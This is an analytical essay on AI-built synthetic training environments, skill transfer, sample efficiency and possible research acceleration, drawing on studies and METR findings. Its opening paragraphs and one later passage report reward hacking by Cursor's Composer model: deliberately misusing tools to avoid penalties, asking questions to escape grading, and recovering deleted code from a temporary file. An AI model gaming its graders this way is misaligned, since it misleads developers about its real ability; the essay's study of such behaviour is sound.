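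A grader based on real users is also subject to Goodhart's law. Cursor at first discarded attempts in which Composer used a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make that error deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch in real use, since users who need something done will complain, but they caught the second trick through their own monitoring of how often Composer edited code.

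Cursor's method also depends on quick feedback. Users usually respond within an hour, and the training works best when their responses are about the version being trained. If a disputed insurance claim takes six months to resolve, a company that releases a new version every five hours will have released more than 800 versions by the time it learns how well the first one handled the claim.

Lu, Xie and colleagues (2026) directly compared real and synthetic data in *SimTrace*, though for predicting what online shoppers do rather than for doing a job. SimTrace removes identifying details from records of real shopping sessions, builds a copy of the shop, and has a language model retrace the sessions there. The researchers then trained a nine-billion-parameter model to predict a shopper's next action. Training on synthetic sessions alone raised its scores by 12 to 21 percentage points. Training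 on just 50 real sessions raised them more, and combining the two added another 1.5 to 8.5 points.

This favours real data, but part of its advantage may be that the real sessions came from the same collection as the test, while the synthetic ones came from other shops. Real and synthetic data did about equally well in predicting purchases, where each synthetic session retraced a real one from the training set.

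The experiment also shows what happens when a language model has to invent a customer, as it would for the homeowner in the insurance example. Given only a description of a shopper, such as how much she cares about price, the model browsed, abandoned its basket or checked out in quite different proportions from real shoppers. The gap was 0.29 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different), and it fell below 0.01 when the model also had a real session to follow. The session includes how the visit ended, so the realism came from the records and not from the model's understanding of shoppers.

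### Anchoring many synthetic tasks with a little real data

SimTrace's best result came from combining the two kinds of data, and several developers now do the same. They treat real data as indispensable, so their approach differs from the picture of a sealed data centre. But they think a small amount is enough, without the laborious deployment throughout the economy that Reed describes, because AI can use it to choose, build and correct a much larger number of synthetic tasks.

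Real data can guide the choice of tasks. *MintAct* (2026), which describes an agent for phones and desktop computers, groups actions from large collections of usage records into skills. Coding agents then build environments and tasks for each skill and revise them until the tasks are solvable. Cursor likewise matches its mix of training tasks to its users' most common requests. For many of Composer 2.5's synthetic tasks, an agent deletes a feature from real software and the model has to rebuild it. Someone once thought that feature worth having, which is at least indirect evidence of its value. The model still found shortcuts, in one case recovering a deleted part of the code from a leftover temporary file.

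Real data can also ground how the simulated world responds. In *Trace2World*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 50 phone apps from 1,570 recordings of people using the real ones. Before writing any code, a language model combines all the recordings of an app into one description of how it behaves. If recordings conflict and nothing explains the difference, the behaviour stays out of the simulation. After building the app, Trace2World replays every recorded workflow in it, compares each step with the original and repairs the differences.

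The step-by-step comparison catches errors that a check on the final result misses. In the Chinese delivery app Meituan, tapping a button to disable quick payment opens a confirmation request. A copy that the researchers built with an earlier method switched the setting off immediately. Its final state was correct, so the copy would have rewarded a model for behaviour that doesn't work in the real app.

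On 200 workflows from ten apps, Trace2World's copies passed all six faithfulness checks 91.1% of the time, compared with 59.8% for the best earlier method and 5% to 8% for builders without recordings. Those builders could hardly have guessed the details of apps they had never seen, so their low scores don't show that invented apps are useless for training. A comparison on real phones is more informative. When Trace2World checked its copies against the recordings, 94.0% of a model's improvement in simulation carried over to the real apps, compared with 54.7% when the builder checked its copies only against its own understanding of the app.

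This is the closest thing to a measurement of Reed's worry. Without an outside check, nearly half of the apparent progress existed only in the simulation, though about 30 recordings per app were enough to recover most of that missing progress. However, the recordings cover only successful attempts, and an app is much easier to copy than a person because it does the same thing for everyone who taps the same button in the same situation.

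The insurance simulation could use closed files in the way Trace2World uses recordings. A researcher would present the simulated claimants with offers from the files and adjust them until they accepted about as often as the real claimants had. For offers that no handler had tried, the insurer would have to make some. To estimate an acceptance rate of around 50% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, it would need about

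1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384

offers. This is a tiny number compared with the millions of attempts in a training run. It covers only one size of offer for one kind of claim, but even a few dozen such combinations would be manageable for a large insurer.

The middle course still gives considerable power to organisations that hold the records, and Reed thinks they have far more bargaining power than they realise. The anchors also need replacing as work changes. Cursor keeps revising its benchmark because its engineers give agents larger and different tasks as the agents improve. The typical task has more than doubled in size since the benchmark's first version.

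Time may be a tighter limit than the amount of data. The insurer could make 384 offers quickly, but it would wait months to learn which settlements held. Companies can wait for results from many jobs at once, but they have to make successive corrections to the same simulation in sequence, because each correction depends on the outcome of the one before. If the simulated claimants need three rounds of correction and each takes six months, the model will take a year and a half to learn the job, however fast the automated researchers work in between.

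## Whether skills learned on synthetic tasks carry over to other work

Correcting the simulated customers of one insurer could take a year and a half, and the economy contains thousands of other jobs. Automated researchers could avoid much of this work if skills transfer, meaning that training on jobs that are easy to simulate also improves a model at jobs that nobody has simulated. They might also avoid it by inventing a more sample-efficient training method, one that lets a model learn a new job from a few weeks of real practice.

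Transfer and sample efficiency predict different things, though people often treat them as one idea. A model with strong transfer should do well on its first day in an unfamiliar job, while a model with high sample efficiency might do badly on the first day and well after a month.

### Replication training and the "GPT-3 moment"

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, forecast in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025) that skills learned through reinforcement learning would transfer much better to other tasks. Before OpenAI's GPT-3, developers usually trained a model on general text and then retrained it for each task. GPT-3 could do many tasks after reading a few examples in its instructions. The founders thought reinforcement learning was still at the stage before GPT-3, because the skills it produced broke down outside the training conditions. They expected training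 across thousands of varied environments to produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks.

Barnett and colleagues also estimated how much training this would take. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, was trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. A person who spent five minutes on each, without a break, would need about six years. Training of this kind on the scale of the largest text-training runs would use about 1,000 times as much computing, which suggests 6,000 years of tasks. They rounded this to 10,000 years because the estimate is uncertain.

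If the average task takes a person eight hours, 10,000 years of non-stop work is about 11 million tasks. These would cost $2 billion to $22 billion at the usual price of $200 to $2,000 each, or about $130 million at the roughly $12 that agents in AutoDataBench spent on each usable task. The forecast therefore depends heavily on making good tasks cheaply.

They proposed replication training for this. A model receives a detailed specification of an existing program, such as a tool that encrypts files, and has to write a program that behaves identically. The grader compares the new program's behaviour with the original's. Developers could do the same with websites, professional software and games. Programmers seldom need an exact copy of existing software, but making one requires a model to follow long instructions precisely, notice its own mistakes and keep working on something that might take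 a person months.

Barnett and colleagues acknowledged that thorough tests would still take a lot of engineering. They also doubted that replication training would be enough to automate all labour. A model might learn to complete any precisely designed software project and still be a poor manager, or plan badly outside software.

### What has happened to the forecast

The forecast gave no date for the change beyond "soon". Sixteen months later, its description of how developers would train models looks largely right. DeepSeek and Cursor have both built large numbers of synthetic tasks, and Forethought's list of current methods includes environments in which AI has to replicate human-built software.

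There is less support for the claim that models trained this way would adapt to almost anything. In May 2026, Reed wrote that he had seen no compelling evidence of such adaptability, although developers had been using reinforcement learning heavily for more than a year and had every reason to demonstrate it. He also noted that when Patel pressed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on this point, Amodei kept comparing the technique to text training at the time of GPT-2, GPT-3's weaker predecessor. Even Forethought regards transfer between environments as limited so far. In spring 2026, Mechanize was still focusing on software engineering and treated all other valuable work as a long-term goal.

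These are mostly opinions, and outsiders can't easily check them. If a leading model does well at an unfamiliar job, only its developer knows whether the training included something similar. The published experiments are easier to interpret, but they are far too small to test the forecast directly. Even a set of 1,700 day-long tasks would amount to less than two years of work, not 10,000.

### Transfer from mathematics and code

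Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 reasoning-tuned models and found that most that did well in mathematics had not improved in other areas. To find out why, they trained copies of one 14-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems in different ways. One copy imitated a stronger model's worked solutions, and another practised by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers. The table gives average scores in percent across the four tests in each group.

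| Tests | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as coding, science and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other language tasks, such as conversation and following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Both copies improved greatly at mathematics, but imitation cut the score on other language tasks by more than half. It also lowered the coding score from 29.7% to 21.9%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 40.6%. So training on the same problems can help or harm other skills, depending on the training method. This matters for automated pipelines because several, including Echoverse in its main experiment, train a small model to imitate a larger one.

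The gains from reinforcement learning may partly reflect ability that a model already had. In one case, a base model's score on a planning test rose from 10.7% to 65.4% after training only on mathematics. The model probably learned to reason at length and give its answer in a usable form, rather than learning most of that planning ability from mathematics.

Other experiments found that transfer depends on which subject a model practices and which it is tested on. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that practice in mathematics improved puzzle-solving but often made coding worse. Practice in coding could make a raw model's replies so rigid that graders failed to find its answers to other questions. *REASONING GYM* (2025), which uses programs to generate tasks, reports that training on games improved algebra by 21.8% and a group of cognitive tasks by 13.1%, even though the model remained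 poor at the games. Absolute Zero also made a large gain in mathematics after practice on coding tasks it wrote itself, which is further evidence that useful transfer doesn't require human-written tasks.

However, all of these tests have answers that are fairly easy to check. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared them with open-ended tasks, and varied both the training questions and the source of the reward. The reward came from either a program that checked answers or a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer. Training on chat questions with a reward model improved mathematics and coding almost as much as training on mathematics did. Transfer in the other direction was weak, because gains on open-ended tasks levelled off whenever a checking program gave the rewards, whatever the training questions were.

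These results are evidence against the idea that models can learn most office work by training on checkable puzzles. A reward model avoids the problem, but it learns from human preferences, so people still have to supply some of the information about what they value. The experiments used small models, and larger ones might transfer more of what they learn.

### Transfer between longer tasks

Results are similarly mixed for models that act over many steps. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents in one environment and tested them in others. Most improved in the unfamiliar environments, though much less than in their own, and some got worse. After training in BabyAI, a simple game about following instructions, seven-billion-parameter models lost an average of 3.23 points in other environments. Their score in WebShop, a simulated online shop, fell from 28.59 to 10.25.

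*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) looked for the features of a training environment that help skills carry over to other environments. Both the amount of information the agent had to interpret and the complexity of the planning seemed to matter. Adding small amounts of irrelevant material to what the agent saw also made it more robust in other environments, perhaps because it had to learn what to ignore. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, note that these features predicted transfer better than realism did. The comparison covered only four environments, but if the result holds more widely, a task can build general skills without resembling any real job, and the lack of economic grounding matters less.

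Ritchie and colleagues' experiment is the clearest case of transfer between kinds of paid work. At Surge AI, they trained a 122-billion-parameter model on 363 office tasks that included no programming. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) later trained a trillion-parameter model on 1,700 coding tasks and tested it on other coding benchmarks. The table shows some results from both experiments.

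| Training tasks | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | Toolathlon (long tasks with many tools) | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| Office work | SWE-Bench Pro (repairing software) | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Coding | SWE-Bench Pro (repairing software) | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| Coding | DeepSWE (adding new features) | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Coding | SWE-Marathon (building complete systems) | 5.0% | 25.0% |

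SWE-Marathon is especially relevant to replication training because its tasks include reproducing software libraries and cloning products. These projects were longer than anything in the training. The number of solved tasks rose only from one to five out of 20, but one attempt shows what the model had learned. It had to write a program to decompress files, with no working copy of the original software to test against. It first wrote a compressor to produce test files, then checked that its decompressor recovered the originals.

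Mehta and colleagues conclude that the training taught "a way of finishing work" more than knowledge of any field, which the model mostly had already. Before training, for example, the model built nearly all of a feature with 20 requirements but put two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of 137 tests. After training, it met every requirement. The office-trained model changed in similar ways. It ran formal tests in 73.3% of its attempts to repair software, up from 37.5%, and the average number of lines it added fell from 416 to 112.

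Each experiment trained one model once, on tasks written by experts, so neither shows that AI-written tasks would work as well. Ritchie and colleagues also had their model imitate 3,000 successful attempts by another model before it practised, which may explain some of its better habits. They did not compare practice on office tasks with an equal amount of coding practice. Still, checking one's work and remembering every requirement are useful in almost any job, and an automated researcher could plausibly teach both without knowing much about the job.

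### Whether software progress means learning from less data

A model with good habits still has to learn how a particular hospital or factory works. Here Forethought relies on AI becoming more sample-efficient. It argues that if software progress continues for long enough, AI should eventually learn a job from as little experience as a person needs. By its description, forecasters use "software progress" to mean getting the same abilities from less computing and less data. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion extrapolate this progress, so on Forethought's account the explosion doesn't need a growing supply of data. Researchers can also reuse the same data in each experiment.

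Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress slightly differently, as needing less computing to train a model to the same ability, through better algorithms or better data. Suppose a developer once needed 100 units of computing to train a model on ordinary web pages, and now needs ten because experts have written better lessons. This counts as tenfold software progress, even though the training method is no better at learning from a given lesson. The developer would gain nothing in a job for which nobody has written lessons.

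Forethought partly accepts this. It says the record of improvement in sample efficiency is unclear, and it is unsure whether ordinary training will ever match people. It suggests that models may instead get better at learning from the material in front of them while they work, without any change to their weights. They might also turn a little real experience into a lot of synthetic practice, or researchers might find a completely different way to train AI. Forethought expects some combination of these to succeed because an intelligence explosion would compress many years of research into one.

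However, Forethought expects that AI will still need far more data than a person when it first matches human researchers, and will catch up in sample efficiency only late in the explosion. Sample efficiency therefore can't do much to start the explosion. Until AI catches up, developers would have to rely on transfer or purpose-built environments.

### The exchange about data progress

Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data explains a large part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. His main example is Qwen3, which is far more capable than the older Llama 2 although the two have nearly the same design. He attributes most of the difference to larger datasets that match the tested skills more closely. He compares the industry's purchases of expert examples and custom environments to the expert systems of earlier decades, for which programmers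 wrote down specialists' knowledge rule by rule. The need for so much effort suggested to him that models still lacked an essential ability to learn, so he came to expect human-level AI somewhat later.

One commenter on Beren's LessWrong essay took the opposite view. AI companies find valuable skills their models lack, build environments for them and add these to the next training run. The commenter thought this process might automate most jobs within a decade or so, even if models never learn as efficiently as people, and said AI was already taking over parts of it. The commenter also suggested that once models had trained on enough varied tasks, each new task might take less additional training, until a few examples were enough. As early evidence, the commenter said that Claude was improving at Pokémon without having trained on it.

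This suggestion connects transfer with sample efficiency, because broad practice would itself make later learning faster. Even a small effect would matter. Suppose the first job takes 10,000 training tasks. If every later job takes just as many, 1,000 jobs will take ten million. If each takes 1% fewer than the one before, the total is about

10,000 / 0.01 = 1,000,000

tasks, however many jobs follow. Transfer experiments don't normally measure this rate. They report how well a model does on a new test, and not how much practice it would need to master the new task. Agent World Model's results improved with more environments, for instance, but its researchers didn't measure whether the trained models then learned further jobs faster. The commenter also wanted to know whether the range of tasks to which models generalise was growing, and pointed out that companies' secrecy about training data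 makes this hard to answer.

The history of software progress doesn't settle the argument either. Other commenters discussed a paper by Gundlach and colleagues that traces a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency to specific algorithms, out of an estimated 22,000-fold gain. That leaves a factor of only about three, but one of the paper's coauthors replied that they had never attributed the remainder to data. They had measured how well a model predicts text, not how well it performs tasks. Beren proposed a more direct test, which is to train old and new designs on both old and new datasets with the same amount of computing and see which change matters more.

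### When the relevant data does not exist

Reed argues that efficiency is useless without data. He asks how well AI would write code today if the internet had never existed, and guesses that AI developers would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to make up for the missing data. He argues that AI companies now lack comparable data for most jobs. His example is closing an investment deal, which has no equivalent of GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

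Multiplying zero data by 1,000 leaves zero, but a job that has no data now may not stay that way. A new employee also starts without any record of the job, and learns by watching colleagues and making mistakes. If AI could learn from a few weeks of such experience, a company could collect enough of it fairly soon after it began to try. Reed's objection is therefore strong against a model that is supposed to master every job before it is deployed, but weaker against Forethought's plan to collect the data after the explosion.

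Reed also doubts that isolated researchers could compare learning methods without real problems, and points out that human learning evolved on a varied set of such problems. Forethought draws the opposite lesson from evolution, arguing that human learning developed for hunting on the savannah yet also works for string theory.

Synthetic tasks may be more useful here than Reed allows, because a model can learn how to find out about the world from tasks that misrepresent it. A researcher who doesn't know how one company's customers behave could simulate thousands of companies with different customers, and reward a model for working out each group's behaviour from a few encounters. No simulation would have to be correct, as long as the real customers resembled some of the simulated ones or differed from them in ways the model could handle. That is still a guess about the world, but it is much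 easier to get right than a prediction of what the customers will do.

### Learning to dispatch repair crews

A hypothetical dispatcher at a regional heating company assigns engineers to repairs. Most of her work happens on a computer, and a researcher could easily simulate the calendar, the map and the list of jobs. But she also knows that the gate at one apartment block is locked until nine, that the software underestimates travel times on market days, and that two of the engineers shouldn't work together. She has never written any of this down, and she might not think to mention some of it.

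A model whose skills transferred well would, from the start, notice double bookings, check that an engineer has the right licence and perhaps ask about access before sending anyone. It would still send the first crew to the locked gate, because it could not have learned about that gate by practising at other companies.

A model with high sample efficiency could learn about the gate from a single failed visit or an overheard phone call, but it would be limited by what happens while it is watching. If a certain type of boiler fails dangerously twice a year on average, the chance of seeing a failure in any four weeks is about 14%. The model might learn about such failures by asking, but otherwise it would have to wait for one, as a human trainee would. Forethought accepts that this kind of apprenticeship would be slower than learning from recordings. Many copies of the model could shadow dispatchers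 at different companies at the same time, but what they learned about one company's gates and engineers would be useless at another.

To test transfer, researchers could train models on ten, 100 and 1,000 kinds of synthetic work, none of them dispatching, and then have each model do the dispatching for past working days at several real companies. If scores on new synthetic tasks kept rising while scores at the companies stayed flat, that would count against the transfer route. The idea of escape velocity would be weakened if the model trained on 1,000 kinds of work needed as much practice as the model trained on ten to match an experienced dispatcher.

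To test sample efficiency, researchers would develop a learning method entirely on digital tasks, then give it the same four weeks beside a dispatcher that a human trainee gets. If it learned new computer games as quickly as people but needed ten times as long as the trainee to learn dispatching, that would count against Forethought's claim that learning methods carry over to real work. If it learned dispatching as quickly as the trainee at company after company, Reed would have to explain how researchers found such a good method without real jobs to test it on.

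## How much AI-built environments could speed up AI progress

If automated researchers could build training environments as good as the ones experts build today, AI progress would probably speed up, but perhaps not by much. Developers have been improving their environments for years, so the current pace already reflects that work. Each new generation of models also needs experiments, computing power and a long training run. A large speed-up would require a loop in which better environments produce models that are better at building environments.

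### Better environments and the existing trend

In 2025, some people thought developers had scaled up reinforcement learning with crude environments, and expected AI abilities to jump once good ones arrived. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued against this in his essay *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*. He thought better environments had already driven a substantial part of the progress since late 2024. On his account, a steady trend is made up of many hard-won improvements, each of which looks to company insiders as if it should break the trend. Progress would have slowed without them, so developers need better environments just to keep up the pace.

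One reply is that developers had only recently begun to take environments seriously, so most of the benefit was still to come. Greenblatt answered that the net gain would be modest, because the extra people and money would come from other work that was nearly as useful. Another reply is that AI will soon cross a threshold and build high-quality environments by itself. Greenblatt saw no reason to expect a threshold. He expected the benefit to arrive gradually, because AI will help people build mediocre environments well before it can build good ones alone.

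He accepted that AIs making their own training environments could in principle cause faster-than-exponential progress, with each doubling coming sooner than the last. But he expected this effect to build up slowly too, and had seen little sign of it in the previous year.

Greenblatt also allowed for the possibility of a breakthrough that breaks the trend. He counted perhaps two clear examples in 20 years, or about one a decade. If such breakthroughs arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in any three years is about 26%, though it might not involve environments.

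His argument is a good reason not to count the same improvement twice, once as part of the trend and again as an addition to it. It is less informative about a time when AI does nearly all the building of environments, because people did much of it during the trend so far.

### What a billion dollars buys

Greenblatt supposed that AI developers might spend 5% of their budgets on environments. For OpenAI, which he expected to spend around $30 billion in 2025, that would be $1.5 billion. Even $1 billion would buy 10 million environments at $100 each, about the price of an hour of a software engineer's time, or 100,000 at $10,000 each.

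AI could produce more tasks for the same money. A usable task in AutoDataBench cost about $12, and at that price $1 billion would buy about 83 million tasks. But training on them also takes computing, which Greenblatt estimated at $10 to $1,000 for a hard coding task. His estimate is lower than Mechanize's $2,400 because he assumed cheaper attempts.

Suppose a task built by an expert costs $1,000 and training on it costs another $1,000. Replacing it with an equally good AI-built task that costs $12 cuts the total from $2,000 to $1,012, so a developer can afford about twice as many tasks. If training costs only $100, the total falls from $1,100 to $112, and the developer can afford nearly ten times as many. Cheaper environments therefore help most with short tasks, which take little computing to train on. Long projects teach the skills that models most lack, but they use so much computing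 that the price of the environment matters less.

### When AI could build environments alone

Greenblatt guessed that human engineers need a few days to make a high-quality new class of environments. He therefore thought AI might have to complete tasks that take a person 24 hours, with at least 80% reliability, before it could make one mostly by itself, with people still offering suggestions. He expected AI to reach that level in perhaps three years, around 2028.

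The measure he had in mind comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it works. METR pays skilled people to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

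1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵇ)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 80%. Neither figure is the time for which a model can work unattended.

In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 63 minutes and a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours. Both figures are approximate because METR corrected a calculation error that March. By the same curve, the model would complete about 43% of 24-hour tasks, roughly half the rate that Greenblatt's guess requires.

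Going from 63 minutes to 24 hours takes about four and a half doublings. METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, the best models would have had an 80% horizon of about five hours by November 2026 and would reach 24 hours around August 2027. With a doubling every seven months, they would reach 24 hours in autumn 2028, close to Greenblatt's estimate.

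There are reasons to expect the later date, or one later still. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Increasing the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours. If the four-month doubling also held in the past, 80% horizons were within that easier range until late 2025, and their growth up to then would be a poor guide to later growth. The writer Ramez Naam also reports, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that the length of real internal tasks that AI completes with 80% success at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

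METR's tasks are also more clearly defined than environment building, since each has clear instructions and a program can score the result. METR found that AI does substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came with a test much closer to environment building. Models had to design new AI evaluations, which, like training tasks, need a problem and a way to score it. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of them useful. This probably understates how well AI could build environments, because an evaluation has to tell researchers something new and a training task does not. Still, the result suggests that a long time horizon is not enough for a model to build useful environments.

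However, a builder may not need 80% reliability. If a program could recognise every failure, a model that succeeded 43% of the time would produce a good environment in just over two attempts on average. EvoEnv and similar systems already work this way, generating many candidates and discarding most. The method fails when a bad environment passes the checks, so for Greenblatt's purposes, how well AI detects its mistakes matters more than how often it makes them.

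### When everything else sets the pace

If nothing else changed, the time spent on the rest of the research cycle would limit how much faster environment building could speed up AI progress. Suppose, for illustration, that one cycle takes 100 days, 30 of which go into building environments. If AI did that part ten times faster, it would take three days, and the whole cycle would take 73 days, making it about 1.37 times as fast. Even if environments appeared instantly, the cycle would still take 70 days, making it about 1.43 times as fast.

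In general, if a step takes up a share *f* of the cycle and becomes *s* times faster, the whole cycle becomes

1 / (1 − *f* + *f* / *s*)

times as fast. Programmers know this formula as Amdahl's law. With a share of 60%, the same tenfold improvement would make the cycle about 2.2 times as fast. Nobody outside the companies knows the true share. Real steps also overlap, since a team can build the next environments while the current model trains, and speeding up work that nobody is waiting for saves no time at all.

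Several parts of the cycle would still take time:

- **Training.** Eth and Davidson accept that training each new generation could take months. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of their report, argues that more efficient algorithms could shorten these runs progressively. Greenblatt notes that companies get only one or a few attempts at a run of the largest size and often make mistakes in them.
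- **Experiments.** A developer has to train models to learn which environments help. About 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments and other work outside the final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite. More environments mean more of these comparisons.
- **Checking graders.** A harder environment usually offers more ways to cheat, so its grader needs more testing. If AI builds ten times as many environments and people still inspect a fixed share of them, the inspectors have ten times as much to do.
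- **Real-world outcomes.** An insurer learns only after months whether a settlement held, however quickly AI wrote the simulated claim.

AI could shorten the first three, but it would have to improve at AI research in general, and not only at building environments.

### When better environments make better builders

The calculation above assumes the builder's skill is fixed. If instead a new set of environments is 10% better than the last, and a model trained in it builds still better ones, later gains depend on how much of each improvement carries over to the next round.

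| Size of each improvement compared with the one before | First five improvements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.3%, 0.6% | Quality levels off at about 21% above the start |
| Equally large | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.2 times as large | 10%, 12%, 14.4%, 17.3%, 20.7% | Growth gets faster |

These numbers are invented too. In the last case, AI would gain more from each round than from the one before, even if every round took the same number of months. Better builders might also be better at designing experiments or making training more efficient, which would shorten the other 70 days of the cycle and remove the limit of 1.43.

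Cunningham and his colleagues, a group of nine economists, worked out when such loops sustain themselves. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI speeds up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training computing. Their model covers all improvements to AI software, not only environments. For progress to accelerate,

return to research × gain in research effort per point × points gained from efficiency

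must exceed 1. The points belong to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. The last term is about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The middle term therefore has to be above 0.15, meaning that each point must make research at least 15% more productive. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 is one point ahead of Opus 4.7. At 15% per point, 4.5 points roughly double research effort, just enough to keep up the pace until efficiency doubles again.

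Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. They base this on reports from Anthropic's engineers that Claude made them four times as productive. The index had risen by 16 points since Anthropic released its first coding agent, when the benefit was unclear. At 9%, doubling efficiency raises research effort only about 1.5 times, so progress would slow unless developers kept adding people and chips. The fourfold figure is probably too high, so the true gain is probably below 9%. But Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point is increasing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

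The conclusion is sensitive to the estimate of algorithmic progress. The threefold figure is from 2024 and covers only learning from text. Cunningham and colleagues also list later estimates for all of training. If everything else in their formula stays the same, using these estimates changes the threshold.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Gain needed per point | If AI makes researchers 4 times as productive (9% per point) | If it makes them twice as productive (4% per point) |
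|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 15% | Too low | Too low |
| 3.5 times | 13% | Too low | Too low |
| 10 times | 7% | High enough | Too low |

Research effort may also have grown faster than the economists assumed. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding rose 100-fold in six months. If effort did grow faster, the return to research would be lower and the threshold therefore higher. Two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026), and little in the table contradicts them. The calibration is more useful for deciding what developers should measure than for judging whether an acceleration has begun.

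Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering text for training was a one-time gain, but that later training data could be easier to expand and automate. They write that developers are only beginning to learn how to build better environments, and that AI could help design future ones. Like Forethought, they find that the feedback loop needs only the narrow abilities used in AI research, so it could speed up while the AI's usefulness in other jobs hardly changed.

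Progress on only part of the problem may also be fast at first and then slow down. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging fruit. If the low-hanging fruit are environments where a program can check the answer, automated builders might bring quick gains and then stall at tasks that need judgement.

### How far a lack of data could slow an explosion

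Forethought expects an intelligence explosion to face two obstacles, a limit on human-quality data and a shortage of material about newly invented techniques. As a rough estimate, it would be surprised if they made the explosion take more than twice as long.

Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes four months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. The first five doublings then take about 11 months. If the obstacles make every doubling take 50% longer, as in Forethought's example, the five take nearly 17 months, but each is still shorter than the last.

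This works only if the handicap stays about the same. If it grew by more than about 43% from one doubling to the next, it would cancel the acceleration. It could conceivably grow that much, because environments may become harder to check as they move further beyond what people understand. Forethought expects the handicap to shrink with new techniques, since the shortage matters less once models learn well from little material. It also points out that developers have been approaching the human ceiling in many areas for some time. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the ceiling probably matters less than Forethought's argument suggests.

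Forethought takes more seriously a related obstacle, which is that some algorithms improve models only when developers also use more computing and data. It suggests that software progress might be half as fast with a fixed amount of computing. That would halve *r*, which has to be above 1 for an explosion to accelerate. If *r* fell from 1.6 to 0.8, for example, the explosion would fizzle out. Forethought says this could plausibly happen, but classifies it as a shortage of computing, not data. A developer with unlimited excellent environments would still face it.

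### Signs of acceleration at Anthropic

More recent evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the models' benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computing was not the reason. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty, and said the benchmarks might exaggerate the improvement because they measure tasks that are easy to check.

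This is faster than Greenblatt expected. He had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). But the larger speed-up doesn't contradict his argument about environments, because the published findings don't separate environment building from the rest of the research. By the bottleneck formula, faster environment building could account for a 1.9-fold speed-up on its own only if it had taken up at least 47% of the cycle. AI more likely helped with many steps at once.

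METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing or data would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. That is the most direct evidence so far against a near-term data bottleneck. But METR said it had little confidence in the finding, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation. Outsiders can't check the finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. People also still directed the work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, summarised METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.
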